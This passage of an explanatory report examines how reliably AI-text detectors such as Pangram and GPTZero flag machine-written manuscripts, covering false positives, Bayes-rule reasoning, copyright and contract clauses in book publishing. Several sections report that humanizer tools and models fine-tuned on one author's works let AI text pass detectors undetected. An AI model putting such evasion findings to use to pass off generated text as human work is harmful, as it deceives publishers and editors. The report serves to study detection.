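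Outside such tests, detectors disagree more. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which an older version of Pangram had labelled AI. The tools disagreed on 118, and in 108 of those Pangram labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human. Both tools rarely flag human text, and in the tests by Karr and colleagues GPTZero missed at least twice as many AI rewrites as Pangram did. Most of the 108 are therefore probably AI articles that GPTZero missed, but this can't be confirmed because nobody knows who wrote them.

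### What a new model does to a detector

A miss rate holds only for the models tested, and AI companies release new ones every few months. Nakajima and Mizuno measured the effect of changing models by training detectors on abstracts rewritten by some models and testing them on abstracts rewritten by others. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released the 23 model versions used between June 2023 and August 2026. Each version reduced 4,000 abstracts to their key points and then wrote new abstracts from those points.

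A detector trained on the same model version it was tested on typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions failed on GPT-5 and Meta's Muse-Glimmer, whose vocabulary had changed sharply, but the age of the training version alone didn't predict failure. A detector trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of rewrites by Qwen3.8, four generations later, while one trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version.

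Detectors trained on newer models also failed on text from an older one. Those trained on OpenAI's three newest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A publisher therefore can't simply replace an old detector with one built for the latest models, because a manuscript submitted this year may contain chapters its author generated two years ago.

Nakajima and Mizuno tried to cover every version by running all 23 detectors, one per version, and flagging a text if any of them did. Together, they caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites, but they also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the detectors' errors had been independent, they would have flagged about 21% (1 − 0.99²³). The actual figure was lower because they often flagged the same abstracts, but each detector still added errors of its own.

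They also trained one detector on a mixture of rewrites from all 23 versions. It wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some. Training it on many more examples didn't help. When they raised the thresholds in the stack so that it also flagged about 1% of human abstracts, the stack missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

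Pangram 3.3.2, a detector that journals can buy, showed the same trade-off more sharply. Nakajima and Mizuno tested it on 400 rewrites by each model version and counted a miss only when it labelled the text fully human. It wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. GPT-5, which had defeated the researchers' own detectors, was the easiest for Pangram to detect, presumably because the company had trained on its text by then. Miss rates also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, so authors who conceal AI use are more likely to escape detection in some fields than in others.

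These miss rates are far higher than those Jabarian and Imas found, mostly because the task was harder. The models were restating a scientist's findings in a short abstract, which left little room for a distinctive style. The study included no Claude models, and Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026. Independent tests of commercial detectors are often of versions that customers can no longer use.

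Pangram has acknowledged the same weakness in its own product. When it released version 3.3 in May 2026, it told customers that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had passed as human in recent weeks, and that the update was meant to fix this. A publisher who screened a manuscript only during those weeks could have accepted AI text that version 3.3 would have caught.

### Light edits, reworked text and fine-tuned models

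The two errors are hard to tell apart in text that a person wrote and a model then polished. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to improve the prose of the abstracts in their study, giving it only the abstract. Pangram 3.2 flagged 64.4% of the results for abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80.1% for those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 37.6% and 48.5%, respectively.

These flags are not false positives in the ordinary sense, though Karr and colleagues treat them as a danger to authors who use AI within the rules. The instructions asked for at least some changes and didn't limit them to grammar, so the model could replace any amount of the wording. A chemist who let a model do this would have submitted a text with a good deal of machine wording, and the detector would be right to flag it. Whether the chemist had done anything wrong would depend on the journal's rules.

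Researchers disagree about how a detector should classify very lightly edited text. One benchmark that Desai and colleagues used counts a text as AI prose when a model has changed about 2% of its words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues left it out of that comparison. Even the best general models were much less reliable on edited text than on fully AI-generated text. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 81% of the human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, compared with 97% of the fully generated ones.

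Some writers put AI text through a humanizer to disguise it. Karr and colleagues ran all their AI rewrites through one commercial humanizer, and both Pangram and GPTZero then missed at least 96% of them. This is a problem for anyone enforcing a rule, because polished abstracts were flagged far more often. An honest author who had a model improve a paragraph was much more likely to be caught than someone who generated the whole text and disguised it.

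Karr and colleagues found catch rates of 4% or less, but other tests of humanizers had very different results. When Jabarian and Imas used a different humanizer in 2025, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. Pangram reports an even higher catch rate for its version 4, 98.83% across 13 humanizers.

Differences in software version and text length may explain the conflict. Karr and colleagues tested Pangram 3.2 on abstracts of a couple of hundred words, and the company lists better detection of humanized text among the improvements in version 3.3. Pangram also chose the 13 humanizers it tested. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the disguised abstracts kept their original meaning, which would matter much more to a novelist than to a spammer.

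Text from models fine-tuned on one author's complete works evaded detectors without any attempt to disguise it. In the blind test of imitated authors by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), Pangram caught nearly all the prompted passages but hardly any of the fine-tuned ones, while GPTZero caught 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Training a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author, so price would be little obstacle to doing this for a whole novel. However, the passages were short, and the detectors were those of 2025.

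Asking a chatbot to imitate an author is a much less effective way to evade detection, at least in fiction. Epoch AI gave each of three models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed one of the 99 fiction pieces and GPTZero missed two, but each missed about a quarter of the scientific ones. An instruction to imitate leaves most of a chatbot's habits in place, so the detectors could still find them in the fiction. They are harder to find in scientific writing, which has a more uniform style whoever writes it.

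### Who gets wrongly flagged?

The best-known finding of bias in detectors comes from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. The rate fell to 11.6% after AI had reworked the essays, according to *Who Wrote This?* (2026). Writers with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose more predictable words, which many early detectors treated as a sign of AI.

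That result no longer holds for the leading commercial tools. In *Pangram 3.3*, the company's account of that version of its detector, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report no false flags on the same 91 essays. This is weak evidence by itself, because the essays have been public for years and, as the researchers warn, developers can easily train on a public benchmark.

Private documents, such as admissions essays, make a better test. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* covers 7,462 applications to an American master's programme between 2020 and 2025. In the three admission rounds before ChatGPT, GPTZero labelled almost no essays as AI-written, and the researchers found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test.

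In the latest round, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. If its false positives remained as rare as they were before ChatGPT, that gap reflects a difference in AI use between the groups. A detector can therefore flag one group far more often than another without falsely flagging it more often, so showing bias requires evidence from texts whose origin is known.

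Free detectors remain erratic, and human editing can shift their results in either direction. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 open detectors, but no commercial ones, on 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers, each before and after professional editing. The documents came from the editing company Wordvice, where one of the three researchers works. For documents from 2018 to 2022, which should contain hardly any AI text, the false positive rate ranged from 0.0% to 100%, depending on the detector.

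| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

After the same human corrections, Fast-DetectGPT rated a document as more like AI and MAGE rated it as less like AI. For several detectors, the shift was larger when the editor had changed more. Both versions were human work, so hiring a copy editor could change whether a publisher using one of these tools flags a novelist's manuscript.

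The rates near 100% reflect the detectors' thresholds more than the writers. Park and colleagues used every detector as released, and some come with settings that are useless in practice. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that one of them, GLTR, flagged 99.3% of another set of human texts with the threshold at 0.5, 21% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95. An institution that uses such a tool without testing it on its own human-written documents doesn't know which of these rates to expect.

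Detectors are less reliable for writers in less widely spoken languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one public detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh and, on the whole, scored them as more likely to be AI than machine-written passages. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars caught only about 15% of the AI text in their multilingual benchmark, and they stopped using it for languages other than English.

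The Authors Guild argues that because models learned from polished, edited prose, the more controlled a writer's style is, the more it may resemble AI output. This is plausible and may be correct for some tools, but results from the best tools don't support it. The Guild's own articles scored 0% on Pangram, and neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged a single passage by Epoch AI's 99 writers, all of them well known.

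Originality.ai did worse with the same writers, flagging 16 of 165 fiction passages, nearly 10%, but only 3 of the 330 blog and scientific passages. Jabarian and Imas had found it almost free of false positives, but their novels were from before 2000 and came from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books. Old-fashioned prose probably looks less like a chatbot's than recent short fiction does, though a different version of the detector could also explain some of the difference.

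Poets are more likely than novelists to have their work mistaken for AI-generated text. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 has a false positive rate of 0.49% for poems and 0.01% for long creative writing in English. The company intends the tool for long passages in complete sentences, and many poems don't fit that description.

Some formats are also more likely to cause false flags. Masrour and colleagues list bullet points, technical manuals, tables of contents, reference sections and dense equations. Las Vergnas notes that, according to the documentation for version 4.1, the detector cannot properly judge reference sections, and extracting text from a PDF can introduce errors. A historian whose publisher uploads the whole PDF, including the bibliography, is therefore more likely to be falsely flagged than one whose publisher uploads only the chapters as a text file.

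### How much of this applies to an unpublished novel?

Very little of the evidence comes from the kind of text that agents and editors receive. The 1,000 novel excerpts in Jabarian and Imas's test averaged under 1,000 words, and some were so old that they had no full stops. Epoch AI's fiction passages were more recent, but there were only 165, each about 500 words long, and all were by published writers. Masrour and colleagues report on 10,495 pieces of long creative writing, but their company chose and tested them itself.

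The 45 scanned books come closest in length, since Pangram processed them from beginning to end. But they were old and had presumably passed through a publisher's editors. The same blogger ran many stories from Royal Road, a website where amateurs post serial fiction, through Pangram and reports that it flagged none from before ChatGPT. These stories are probably the closest thing to a slush pile in any of these tests. But the blogger gives no counts, and Pangram's makers could have found the stories on the open web.

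Nobody has tested detectors on full-length drafts that unknown living writers have worked on since 2022. Researchers can't use older text instead, and for new text they need proof other than its date, such as a record of the drafting, that the writer worked without AI. The published tests are consistent with a false positive rate for such manuscripts as low as the rate for old novels, or several times higher.

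The miss rates are just as uncertain, and they may be too high or too low. Most of the high ones come from scientific abstracts, and Epoch AI's imitations suggest that AI fiction is easier to detect, since Pangram missed 25 scientific passages for every piece of fiction it missed. But nearly all the AI text in these tests came straight from a model or from a single round of rewriting. A novelist may generate a chapter, rewrite half of it by hand, have a second model tighten the dialogue and send the result to a copy editor, and no published miss rate covers text produced that way.

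## What does a flag prove about one manuscript?

Researchers measure a detector's published error rates on texts whose origin they already know, by counting the share it labels wrongly. An editor with a flagged manuscript doesn't know its origin and needs the probability that a flagged text is AI-generated. This probability is called the positive predictive value, and it can't be calculated from the false positive rate alone.

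Even careful testers can confuse a detector's false positive rate with the chance that a flagged passage is human. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the blog post about the 45 scanned books, gives Pangram's false positive rate as one in 10,000 and takes this to mean that a flagged passage has a one in 10,000 chance of being human. If one passage in a hundred is AI text and the detector catches two-thirds of those, the chance is about one in 68.

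### Counting the flags

Suppose a publisher receives 2,000 manuscripts in a year, and 200 of them (10%) contain AI text. Its detector catches two-thirds of those 200, about 133, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 1,800, which is 18. About 88% of the 151 flagged manuscripts therefore contain AI text.

The same count works for any inbox. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of AI texts that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, then AI texts with a flag make up *b* × *c* of all submissions, and human texts with a flag make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. Therefore

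positive predictive value = (*b* × *c*) ÷ [*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The table below applies it to the 2,000 manuscripts, using error rates from Nakajima and Mizuno's tests on scientific abstracts. The first two rows are for Pangram 3.3.2, which caught about two-thirds of the AI rewrites. The first row uses its measured false positive rate, and the second uses the upper confidence limit for that rate. The third row repeats the 1% example above, and the last is for Nakajima and Mizuno's stack of 23 detectors.

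| False positive rate | AI texts caught | Wrong flags if 10% are AI | Flags that are right | Wrong flags if 1% are AI | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | two-thirds | 0.4 | 99.7% | 0.4 | 97% |
| 0.11% | two-thirds | 2 | 98.5% | 2 | 86% |
| 1% | two-thirds | 18 | 88% | 20 | 40% |
| 11.9% (stack) | 98.6% | 214 | 48% | 236 | 8% |

If only 1% of submissions contain AI text, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will flag mostly honest authors. The stack catches nearly all AI text, but at the higher base rate it still produces more wrong flags (214) than right ones (197).

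The uncertainty in a measured false positive rate matters most when AI text is rare. Pangram's measured rate of 0.02% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.0005% to 0.11%. If the true rate were 0.11%, the positive predictive value would fall by only about one percentage point at a 10% base rate. At a 1% base rate, the share of flagged authors who are honest would rise from one in 35 to one in seven.

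A detector may also do worse on real submissions than on the texts used to set its threshold. Visokay and colleagues set an open version of Pangram to flag 1% of human benchmark texts, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022. Web pages contain clutter that manuscripts don't, but if the error rate rose as much at the publisher with 200 AI manuscripts, the detector would wrongly flag 81 manuscripts instead of 18, and only 62% of its flags would be right.

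Publishers rarely know what share of their submissions is AI-generated, but they can count how many the detector flags. If the detector's false positive rate is *f*, then on average it wrongly flags at most *f* of all submissions. Dividing *f* by the share of submissions flagged therefore gives an upper limit on the expected share of flags that are wrong. A publisher whose detector has a 1% false positive rate and flags 7.6% of manuscripts can expect at most about 13% of those flags to be wrong. If it flags 1.7%, up to about 60% could be. Publishers can calculate this limit without estimating how many AI texts the detector misses.

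As AI text spreads, a flag from the same detector becomes more likely to be correct, but an honest writer's chance of being flagged stays the same. A clean result is also only partial evidence that a person wrote the manuscript. If 10% of manuscripts are AI-generated and the detector catches two-thirds of them, 3.6% of the manuscripts that pass are still AI-generated (67 of about 1,849).

### Three hundred windows in one book

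An error in one window out of 10,000 would put a false flag in about 3% of human-written novels of 300 windows. Chakrabarty and colleagues quote a higher rate for Pangram 3.3, 0.04%, which is an average over many kinds of text. If that applied to each window, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be

1 − 0.9996³⁰⁰ ≈ 11%

About 200 of the 1,800 honest authors would then have a flagged window somewhere. A publisher that treated any flagged window as proof would accuse as many honest novelists as dishonest ones, even if it caught all 200 AI novels. Nearly half of the books that the sales study classed as having light AI text would also be human work, wrongly flagged.

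The study's own data suggest that the real error rate was lower. Books with no flagged text accounted for close to 100% of sales in early 2023, when hardly any novels contained AI text. If Pangram had wrongly flagged 11% of human novels, that share should have been nearer 89%, unless the wrongly flagged books sold very badly. Pangram also flagged none of the roughly 8,025 human segments in the scanned books. At an error rate of 0.04% per segment, it should have flagged about three, and the chance of it flagging none would have been about 4%. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports a rate of 0.0041% for version 4, based on the company's benchmarks. At that rate, the chance of a false flag somewhere in a novel would drop to 1.2%.

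The assumption of independence is also doubtful. The same person wrote all 300 windows, usually in one voice, so a style that resembles a chatbot's on page 10 probably still does on page 200. A file-conversion fault may recur in every chapter. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, a post on a software vendor's blog, version 4 cuts long documents into overlapping windows, so neighbouring windows share some of their words and probably some of their errors.

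The evidence on how strongly false flags cluster is mixed. Visokay and colleagues found that the open Pangram model's false flags on old web pages clustered within websites, probably because the model reacted to page templates. The study of admissions essays found much less clustering. In the 2020 round, Pangram wrongly labeled 1.4% of essays "AI" or "mixed". Each applicant wrote five essays, so independent errors would have affected about 6.8% of applicants, and 6.3% were actually affected. But the five essays answered different questions and Pangram checked each one separately, while the chapters of a novel have far more in common.

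If false flags clustered on certain authors, most honest authors would benefit but a few would be badly hurt. Suppose the detector still wrongly flags 0.04% of windows on average, but all the errors fall on one novelist in a thousand, with 40% of their windows flagged. Among 1,800 honest novels, about two would then have some 120 flagged windows each, and the rest would have none. Those two novelists would look as guilty as someone who had generated a third of a book.

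An editor therefore learns more from the number of flagged windows than from the presence of one. If errors are independent and affect 0.04% of windows, only 0.7% of human novels have two or more flagged windows and about 0.03% have three or more, so chance alone almost never produces a high share. A style that the detector misclassifies could still produce one, and the position of the flags can help an editor judge whether it did. If chapters 12 to 15 are flagged from end to end and the rest of the book is clean, the author's style is a poor explanation, because it runs through the whole book. Flags spread thinly over every chapter could come from that style or from light polishing with a model. A flag confined to a table is more likely to be an artefact, like those in the scanned books.

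Missed detections also tend to occur together in the same manuscript. A detector that catches two-thirds of short AI passages will almost certainly flag at least one passage in a novel generated with an ordinary chatbot. But if the novel came from a model fine-tuned on one author's style, the detector may miss every passage for the same reason it misses one.

Ten publishers that run the same manuscript through the same version of Pangram and get the same flag have only one piece of evidence, because the tool repeats its errors. A flag from an unrelated detector can add evidence. On 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues found that the open Pangram model and Binoculars both flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Suppose two detectors with independent errors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts and catch two-thirds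 of AI texts. If 1% of all texts are AI-generated, a flag from one detector is right 40% of the time and a flag from both is right 98% of the time. Requiring both flags would catch only about 44% of the AI texts, or somewhat more if the detectors tend to miss the same ones. Errors that are independent on web pages may also not be independent on novels, since very plain prose might mislead both tools.

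### Setting the threshold by cost

How much evidence is enough depends on what a mistake costs. Let *K* be the cost of a wrong accusation divided by the cost of a miss. If the probability that a text is AI-generated is *p*, accusing the author carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *K*, and letting the text through carries an expected cost of *p*. Accusing is the cheaper choice only when

*p* > *K* ÷ (*K* + 1)

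If a wrong accusation is five times as bad as a miss, the editor should be more than 83% sure before accusing an author. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 95%, and at 200 times it is 99.5%.

The threshold can be chosen in the same way. *SnapJudge* reports the share of AI-generated prose that one of its detectors caught at each of five false positive rates. The table applies those results to the 2,000 manuscripts, 200 of which contain AI text, and measures the total harm from errors in units of one miss.

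| False positive rate | AI texts caught | Honest authors flagged | AI texts missed | Cost if *K* = 5 | Cost if *K* = 20 | Cost if *K* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92.0% | 1.8 | 16 | 25 | 52 | 376 |
| 0.05% | 91.3% | 0.9 | 17 | **22** | 35 | 197 |
| 0.01% | 87.8% | 0.18 | 24 | 25 | **28** | 60 |
| 0.005% | 86.2% | 0.09 | 28 | 28 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.001% | 81.5% | 0.02 | 37 | 37 | 37 | **41** |

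The best setting, in bold, gets stricter as accusations do more harm and as AI text gets rarer. If only 1% of the manuscripts contained AI text, the best setting for *K* = 5 would move from 0.05% to 0.005%. On prose, cutting this detector's false flags a hundredfold lowers the share of AI text it catches by only about 10 percentage points. On mathematical proofs, the same change lowers it by 24 points.

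*K* depends mainly on what happens after a flag. If an editor only reads the manuscript again, a wrong flag wastes an hour, and a loose threshold makes sense. If the publisher cancels the book, the author may lose their advance and their reputation. Pangram acknowledges that false accusations can cause "reputational damage, emotional trauma, and other undue harm". Most of that harm falls on the author, while the publisher chooses the threshold and bears much of the harm from a miss. A publisher that counts only its own losses will therefore set *K* too low.

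Detector companies partly decide the balance between false positives and misses for their customers. Pangram says it trained and calibrated version 3.1 so that a false positive would be five times less likely than a miss. For version 4, The Decoder reports a miss rate of 0.34% and a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a ratio of about 83. These ratios don't measure how much harm each error does, and the right balance also depends on what share of a publisher's submissions are AI-generated. Publishers can still decide how much of a manuscript must be flagged before they act. In the sales study, raising the cutoff for substantial AI text from 25% to 50% moved 712 of the 14,419 books out of that group.

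No threshold removes all errors. *Who Wrote This?*, an essay by the mathematical scientist Santiago Schnell, shows why with a simplified case in which every text comes either from a person or from a model. Each possible text has some probability of being produced by a person and some probability of being produced by a model. The overlap between human and AI writing is the sum, over all texts, of the smaller of these two probabilities. If the two sources are equally common, even the best possible detector has an error rate of half the overlap, so an overlap of 2% means an error rate of at least 1%. A longer text can give the detector more evidence. But to be certain that a particular manuscript is AI-generated, an editor would have to believe that no person could have written it.

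### AI wording and deception

A correct flag means that a model supplied or reworked some of the words. A publisher that cancels a contract over AI usually also alleges that the author used a model in a way the agreement forbade and concealed it. Schnell separates four claims: the text resembles AI writing, a model probably produced it, this author used a model, and this author broke a rule. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a detector can help only with the first two.

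A flag is weaker evidence that an author broke a rule than that the text contains AI wording. Suppose a flag is 97% likely to be right about the wording, but one in five authors whose books contain AI wording used it within the rules or didn't know it was there. The probability that this author broke a rule is then 0.97 × 0.8, or about 78%. The one-in-five figure is invented, and a publisher would struggle to find the real one because it depends on how clear the contract is and who else handled the text. A freelance editor or a co-writer, for instance, may have run a chapter through a chatbot.

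GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, suggested structures for Schnell's essay and generated parts of the early drafts. Schnell then rewrote most sections and sometimes had another model edit the language. A detector that flagged the essay could be right about the wording, but it would be unfair to call Schnell deceptive, because the essay describes this process at the end.

A detector that judges wording can also miss AI use that a publisher cares about. Desai and colleagues separate a text's prose from its ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. Their test texts include stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. Pangram 4.1 labelled 96% of these as human, which is correct for the prose, but a magazine with a complete ban on AI would still want to refuse all of them.

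Some general-purpose models can detect whether a story's ideas came from AI, but not yet dependably. On a small set of these stories, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated 98% of the time, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so 30% of the time. Even a perfect judgement about the ideas and prose would not show what the author had told the publisher or what the contract allowed. The evidence for that is in the contract and the correspondence, and sometimes in the author's drafts.

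## Where in publishing are detectors used now, and for what purpose?

Penguin Random House, one of the five largest American trade publishers, has said publicly that it uses detection software, according to the industry reporter Jane Friedman (2026) in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*. In early 2026, by Friedman's account, no major commercial publisher had yet announced that it screened manuscripts this way. Others may now do so without announcing it. Scholarly publishers started earlier and have released more figures. An editor's purpose in using a detector depends on the text's stage in the publishing process and on what the publisher stands to lose, which for book publishers is first of all copyright.

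### What a publisher is buying

A publisher that pays an advance gets an exclusive right to sell the text. In March 2023, the US Copyright Office said that copyright does not protect material generated by a machine without sufficient human authorship. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had already challenged that principle after the Office refused to register an image he credited to an AI system alone. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled that copyright requires a human author. *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post on the year's disputes, reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place.

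The refusal to hear Thaler's case was not a ruling on its merits, and the case was unusually simple because Thaler claimed no human author at all. It doesn't settle how much a person must contribute before AI output becomes that person's work, which the Copyright Office judges case by case. According to Friedman's guide to the law for writers, people own the sentences they write, their creative changes to AI output, and the way they select and arrange it. They don't own passages that a model wrote, however elaborate the prompts. Using AI for research, outlining or editing doesn't affect the copyright in the human-written text.

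Friedman cites Elisa Shupe, an Army veteran who relied heavily on ChatGPT to write a self-published novel. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recognised Shupe as the author only of the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the AI-generated text. Nobody may copy the whole book without permission, but copyright doesn't protect its individual AI-generated sentences.

If a publisher pays $200,000 for a 30-chapter novel and a model wrote six of the chapters, reprinting the whole novel infringes copyright, but reprinting only those six may not. In court, the publisher might also have to show which chapters the author wrote. SmarterArticles suggests that an exclusive right with unknown gaps may be worth nothing. That overstates the problem for a mostly human-written book, since piracy usually means copying all of it, but it is closer to the truth for a novel written entirely by a model. In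 either case, the publisher can't easily check what it is buying. In the summer of 2026, a $2.4 million deal with Macmillan's Minotaur Books collapsed because nobody could verify the manuscript's authenticity, according to OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026).

British law protects computer-generated works and treats the person who made the arrangements for creating them as the author. A British publisher therefore faces less copyright risk at home. Yet a British publisher's check led an agent to unwind the deals for a romance novel in November 2026. The publisher may have been concerned about American sales or readers' reactions.

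A detector gives only a rough indication of how much of a text the author can hold copyright in. A chapter that Pangram labels "lightly AI-assisted" probably still belongs to the author, apart from any wording the model added. Only long stretches labelled "fully AI-generated" suggest the kind of gap in copyright protection that worries publishers.

### The author's promise

Many book contracts include a warranty, a binding promise that the manuscript is the author's original work. The Authors Guild warns that authors who include AI-generated text without disclosing it may therefore be in breach. This is open to argument, because publishers wrote the older warranty wording mainly to guard against plagiarism, and AI-generated text doesn't necessarily copy anyone.

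The Authors Guild has since drafted a clause clarifying that "original to the author" means that the author wrote the text. The author must disclose any AI-generated text and may include no more than a minimal amount. The draft wording, which a reader posted on the crime-writing blog Kill Zone (2026), lets the parties set that limit at either a "de minimis" amount or 5%.

In a 90,000-word novel, 5% is 4,500 words, or about 15 windows if a detector divides the book into 300. A numerical limit like this encourages publishers to use detection software. But the clause limits only AI-generated text, so an editor who counted every window with any AI label, as the study of Amazon sales did, would also count AI polishing, which the author never promised to avoid. Only windows labelled "fully AI-generated" are relevant to the limit, and even those labels are estimates.

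The Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* are proposals that authors and agents may request and publishers are free to adopt, so they don't show what most contracts contain. Some of the earliest AI clauses in trade contracts restricted publishers. *Some Publishers Begin to Add AI Language to Contracts* (Hershberger, 2024) reports that by May 2024, Penguin Random House, Hachette and Macmillan had standard language promising not to train AI on an author's work, or license it for training, without express permission.

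The Guild also wants to stop publishers from using AI to edit manuscripts substantively, but would allow basic spelling and grammar tools. If an in-house editor runs a chapter through a chatbot and the author approves the result, any later detector flag will be attributed to the author. Friedman advises writers to agree with their editors in writing on the use of AI before work begins, because an author who approves the edits is generally responsible for the finished text.

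### Sorting what arrives unasked

An editor who screens unsolicited work has no obligation to the writer, so a detector's mistakes do the editor little harm. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes how they can hurt a writer. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detection tools had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw says the sample was entirely human-written and told the client so, but she didn't argue further because the job was minor. Such mistakes rarely become known because most rejected writers never learn the reason, and few have enough at stake in one submission to argue.

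Price limits how widely a magazine can screen. At Pangram's price of 5 cents per 100 words, checking 1,000 stories of 5,000 words would cost $2,500, enough to buy five of them at Uncanny Magazine's rate. Checking only the first 500 words of each would cost $250 but would miss AI text that appears only later in a story.

In 2023, Neil Clarke at *Clarkesworld* responded to a flood of AI stories by banning the people who sent them. *The New Atlantis*, an American journal of science and technology, now refuses any AI-generated or AI-edited text, even if AI only fixed the grammar. If an essay reads like AI, the editors presume AI wrote it, and the writer has to prove otherwise. The journal's unsolicited submissions rose from under 10 a month before ChatGPT to 83 in July 2026, according to Entangled Text's *The New Atlantis bans all AI-written text* (2026), a news item from a company that sells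 AI writing tools.

The presumption spares the editors from proving anything, but it depends on their ability to recognise AI writing when they read it. Most people in the detective-fiction experiment couldn't recognise a model's writing in short excerpts, although an experienced editor with a whole essay would probably do better. The grammar rule is even harder to enforce, because a writer who accepts a few corrections from an AI tool leaves almost nothing for an editor or a detector to find.

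A wrong verdict can also affect more than one submission. Undark's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* allows contributors to the online science magazine to brainstorm with AI, but bars anyone who submits work "substantially produced by AI" from writing for the magazine again. A freelancer wrongly judged to have done so would lose a client as well as a fee.

Literary agents mostly screen for AI use by asking writers about it. Vicky Weber of the Creative Media Agency uses a submission form that blocks writers who say they used AI, and it had blocked about 25 when Friedman spoke to agents about the practice. Weber can't sell AI-generated material to publishers because of the copyright problem. But a blocked writer can submit again and change the answer, so the form stops only those who keep answering honestly. Joe Biel, the founder of Microcosm Publishing, receives AI-generated material every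 day and finds it easy to turn down because it "says nothing at length".

### Whether an agent should check

In *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?*, the literary agent Kate McKean (2026) puts the chance that an agent will run a detector on a manuscript at about one in a thousand, even though agents vouch for the novels they take on to every editor who receives them. McKean would reject a manuscript that felt like AI because it would probably also feel dull or too familiar, and agents don't need proof to turn a book down. If McKean had doubts about a client's book, McKean would reread it and talk to the client. At least one agent, however, has asked to see a full manuscript and then rejected it because Pangram labelled it AI.

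McKean's approach makes sense for an agent with far more submissions than places, but it is hard on honest writers whose style resembles AI text. McKean would probably also pass on an excellent manuscript that seemed AI-written, on the theory that another agent will take it if it is genuine. If several agents reason the same way, they may all reject such a writer without mentioning AI. A good detector's finding that the manuscript is human-written could persuade one of them to keep reading.

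Other agents see a use for detection software. Jennifer Herrera of the David Black Literary Agency told Friedman that colleagues had discussed buying a detection system, and that publishers were using such tools or soon would be, because they need to know that copyright will protect the books they acquire. Price is hardly an obstacle, since a $40 check costs little compared with an agent's $3,000 commission on a $20,000 advance.

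The choice of detector can change the result. Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates, a London agency, described her precautions in a letter that Kathleen Schmidt reposted in November 2026. O'Keefe had asked a new client on their first call whether AI had played any part in the book, and the agency's contract with its clients bans AI use beyond background research. She then ran portions of the novel through Grammarly's detector and Winston, and both labelled them human. A British publisher later tried Pangram, which indicated AI generation, and O'Keefe dropped the author, who denies having used a language model for the prose.

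The disagreement doesn't show which tool was right. A clean score is reassuring only if the tool rarely misses AI text, and O'Keefe tested only parts of the book. An agent can find out what a publisher's check will show only by running the same software on the whole manuscript.

Agents also disagree about which uses of AI count. Weber tells writers who used AI to generate ideas that they can answer "no" on the form. McKean counts asking a chatbot for editorial feedback as using AI to write the book. Neither use affects copyright. If the author does all the writing, neither leaves AI wording for a detector to find, so agents have to rely on what the author tells them.

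### Before the contract and after it

A publisher has the most to gain from running a detector just before it makes an offer. Friedman's *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (2026) describes how Pangram may label the first seven paragraphs of a chapter human, the next 18 AI and the last one human, or find one chapter entirely human and another entirely AI. The editor can then ask the author how AI was involved, or decide that the book isn't worth the risk. Declining to bid breaks no promise and requires no proof, so a flag can be reason enough not to make an offer, even though it could never justify cancelling a sale already agreed.

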